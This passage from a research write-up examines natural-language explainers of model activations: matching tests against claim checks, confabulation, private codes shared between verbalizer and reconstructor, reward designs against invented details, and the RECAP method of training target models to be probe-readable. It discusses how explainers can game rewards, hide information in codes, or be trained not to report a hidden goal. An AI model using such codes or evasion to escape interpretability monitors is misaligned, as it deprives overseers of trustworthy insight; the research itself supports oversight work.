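### Reading specificity and truth together

Because either score can mislead on its own, it helps to compare a matching test with a check of the claims:

| | Checked claims mostly true | Checked claims mostly false |
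|---|---|---|
| **Explanations identify their activations** | Informative about the text; claims about the model's reasoning still need other evidence | Confabulation that carries information, or a private code |
| **Explanations don't identify their activations** | Template collapse, usually into safe generalities | Stock errors or random guesses |

An independent reader can help separate the two possibilities in the upper right cell. The NLAs that Lek and colleagues retrained belong there, since they did well on hard negatives while about 80% of their checked claims lacked support. If their explanations were a pure private code, only the trained reconstructor would find the right activation. The judge in the hard-negatives test hadn't trained with the verbalizer, so at least some of the information was in ordinary language.

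The truth check covers only part of an explanation. Anthropic has said that invented facts about a text are easy to catch by checking the original, but claims about a model's reasoning are harder to verify. Šekrst and Geld give the example of the claim that a model believes it is being tested. Steering the model and editing its prompts changed how often the Claude NLA produced this claim, but a state that only detected artificial-looking prompts could have led to the same results.

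### Guards and their costs

A reconstructor from outside the training pair can expose private codes, but it requires separate training and may work poorly on new explanations. Using it as the reward could also train the verbalizer to exploit its quirks. It is safer to keep one such reconstructor out of the verbalizer's training and use it only for testing.

A trainer could have an unrelated model paraphrase every explanation before the reconstructor reads it. Codes based on odd wording would then earn little reward, but false content would remain. At Bazzani and Mossing's batch size, each training step would need 2,048 paraphrases. Paraphrasing would also remove some useful precision, as it did when Dingeto paraphrased the released Qwen NLA's explanations. Nobody seems to have trained an NLA this way.

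Bazzani and Mossing added a judge reward at the end of training to check claims against the source text. It substantially improved accuracy, but it also made the NLA less sensitive to concepts injected into the target model's activations, and longer use risks making explanations vague. Sensitivity probably fell because an injected concept is present in the activation but not in the text, so a judge given only the text would mark any mention of it as false. The same bias could train an explainer not to report a hidden goal. Lek and colleagues left the source text out of their reward partly because of this kind of bias.

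A simpler check, used in *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, needs no judge. It adds a reward equal to the share of names and numbers in an explanation that appear in the source text. Over 800 steps, this share rose from 12.4% to 41.7%, while FVE stayed at about 0.42. Evidently, true details could support reconstruction as well as false ones had. But copying words from the text also earns this reward, so training on it could lead to text inversion, which the post doesn't test for.

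Checking claims only after training is less effective if the explainer rarely writes accurate explanations. When Dingeto had a judge choose the most truthful of five equally specific explanations, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

True claims recur across explanations of nearby tokens more often than false ones, but so do stock phrases. Private codes might recur too, because neighbouring activations often have similar content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for recurrence over the last ten tokens of each text, which can mean generating up to 5,000 tokens to check one explanation. Repetition is most useful for checking claims that are rare in explanations of other texts and that an independent scorer can also use.

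**Permission to stay general.** An explainer is less likely to invent a name if leaving it out costs nothing. Suppose a true claim earns 1, a false one loses c and an omitted one earns 0. A claim is then worth making only if its chance of being true exceeds c/(1 + c):

| Penalty c | Claim must be true more often than | Types of claim worth making, at the Opus 4.6 NLA's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
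| 0.25 | 20% | Themes, entities and details |
| 1 | 50% | Themes only |
| 2 | 67% | None |

A small change in the penalty can replace invented details with vague explanations, or with none at all. Some individual claims are also much more certain than the averages indicate. Rewarding specific claims more would partly offset the vagueness, but it would again make some unlikely details worth guessing. A trainer adjusting the penalty therefore needs to monitor both hard-negative separation and claim accuracy.

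### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto's own remedy changes the target model instead of the explainer. RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors, adds small linear predictors, or heads, to one of the target model's layers. During training, they have to predict chosen facts from the activation, such as which words occurred recently. The total loss is

L = L_language + w · L_heads

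where w sets how much the predictions matter compared with ordinary language modelling. This pushes the target model to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. Dingeto measures success with newly trained probes, since the original heads could share a private code with the model.

In the invented stories, the probes recovered all the chosen content, and language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. New NLAs trained on these models stated the content correctly almost every time, and none of the five runs developed private codes.

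The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. With 64 chosen words, probes could reliably detect whether each word had occurred, and the increase in loss, about 0.010 nats, was too small to distinguish from zero. But only 44% of the words that a new NLA named were actually in the text, compared with 6% without RECAP. The share of named words that affected reconstruction exceeded the share that were true by 33 percentage points with RECAP and 42 without it. Even with RECAP, then, at least 33% of the named words were false but useful to the reconstructor.

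The probe was more reliable than the explanation. It ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 on the model without RECAP. Dingeto also simulated an attacker who replaces true words with whichever false ones keep the reconstruction score highest. The attacker avoided about 87% of the usual loss in score, but the probe still separated true from false words with an AUC of 0.952. Without RECAP, the AUC was 0.508, no better than chance.

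The protection covers only the content that the trainer chose. On words outside the list, RECAP gave no advantage (0.66 against 0.70). Choosing more content also leads to a larger loss, 0.14 to 0.20 nats for 512 words. When fine-tuning continued without the heads, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps, although using the heads at every tenth step preserved much of it.

RECAP also has to be part of the target model's training, so an auditor can't add it to a finished model. It suits facts that a developer knows in advance will need checking, because an auditor looking for an unexpected goal would have no prediction target to give the heads. RECAP shows what an activation contains, but not whether the model uses that content. In Dingeto's tests, altering the activation barely changed the model's behaviour.
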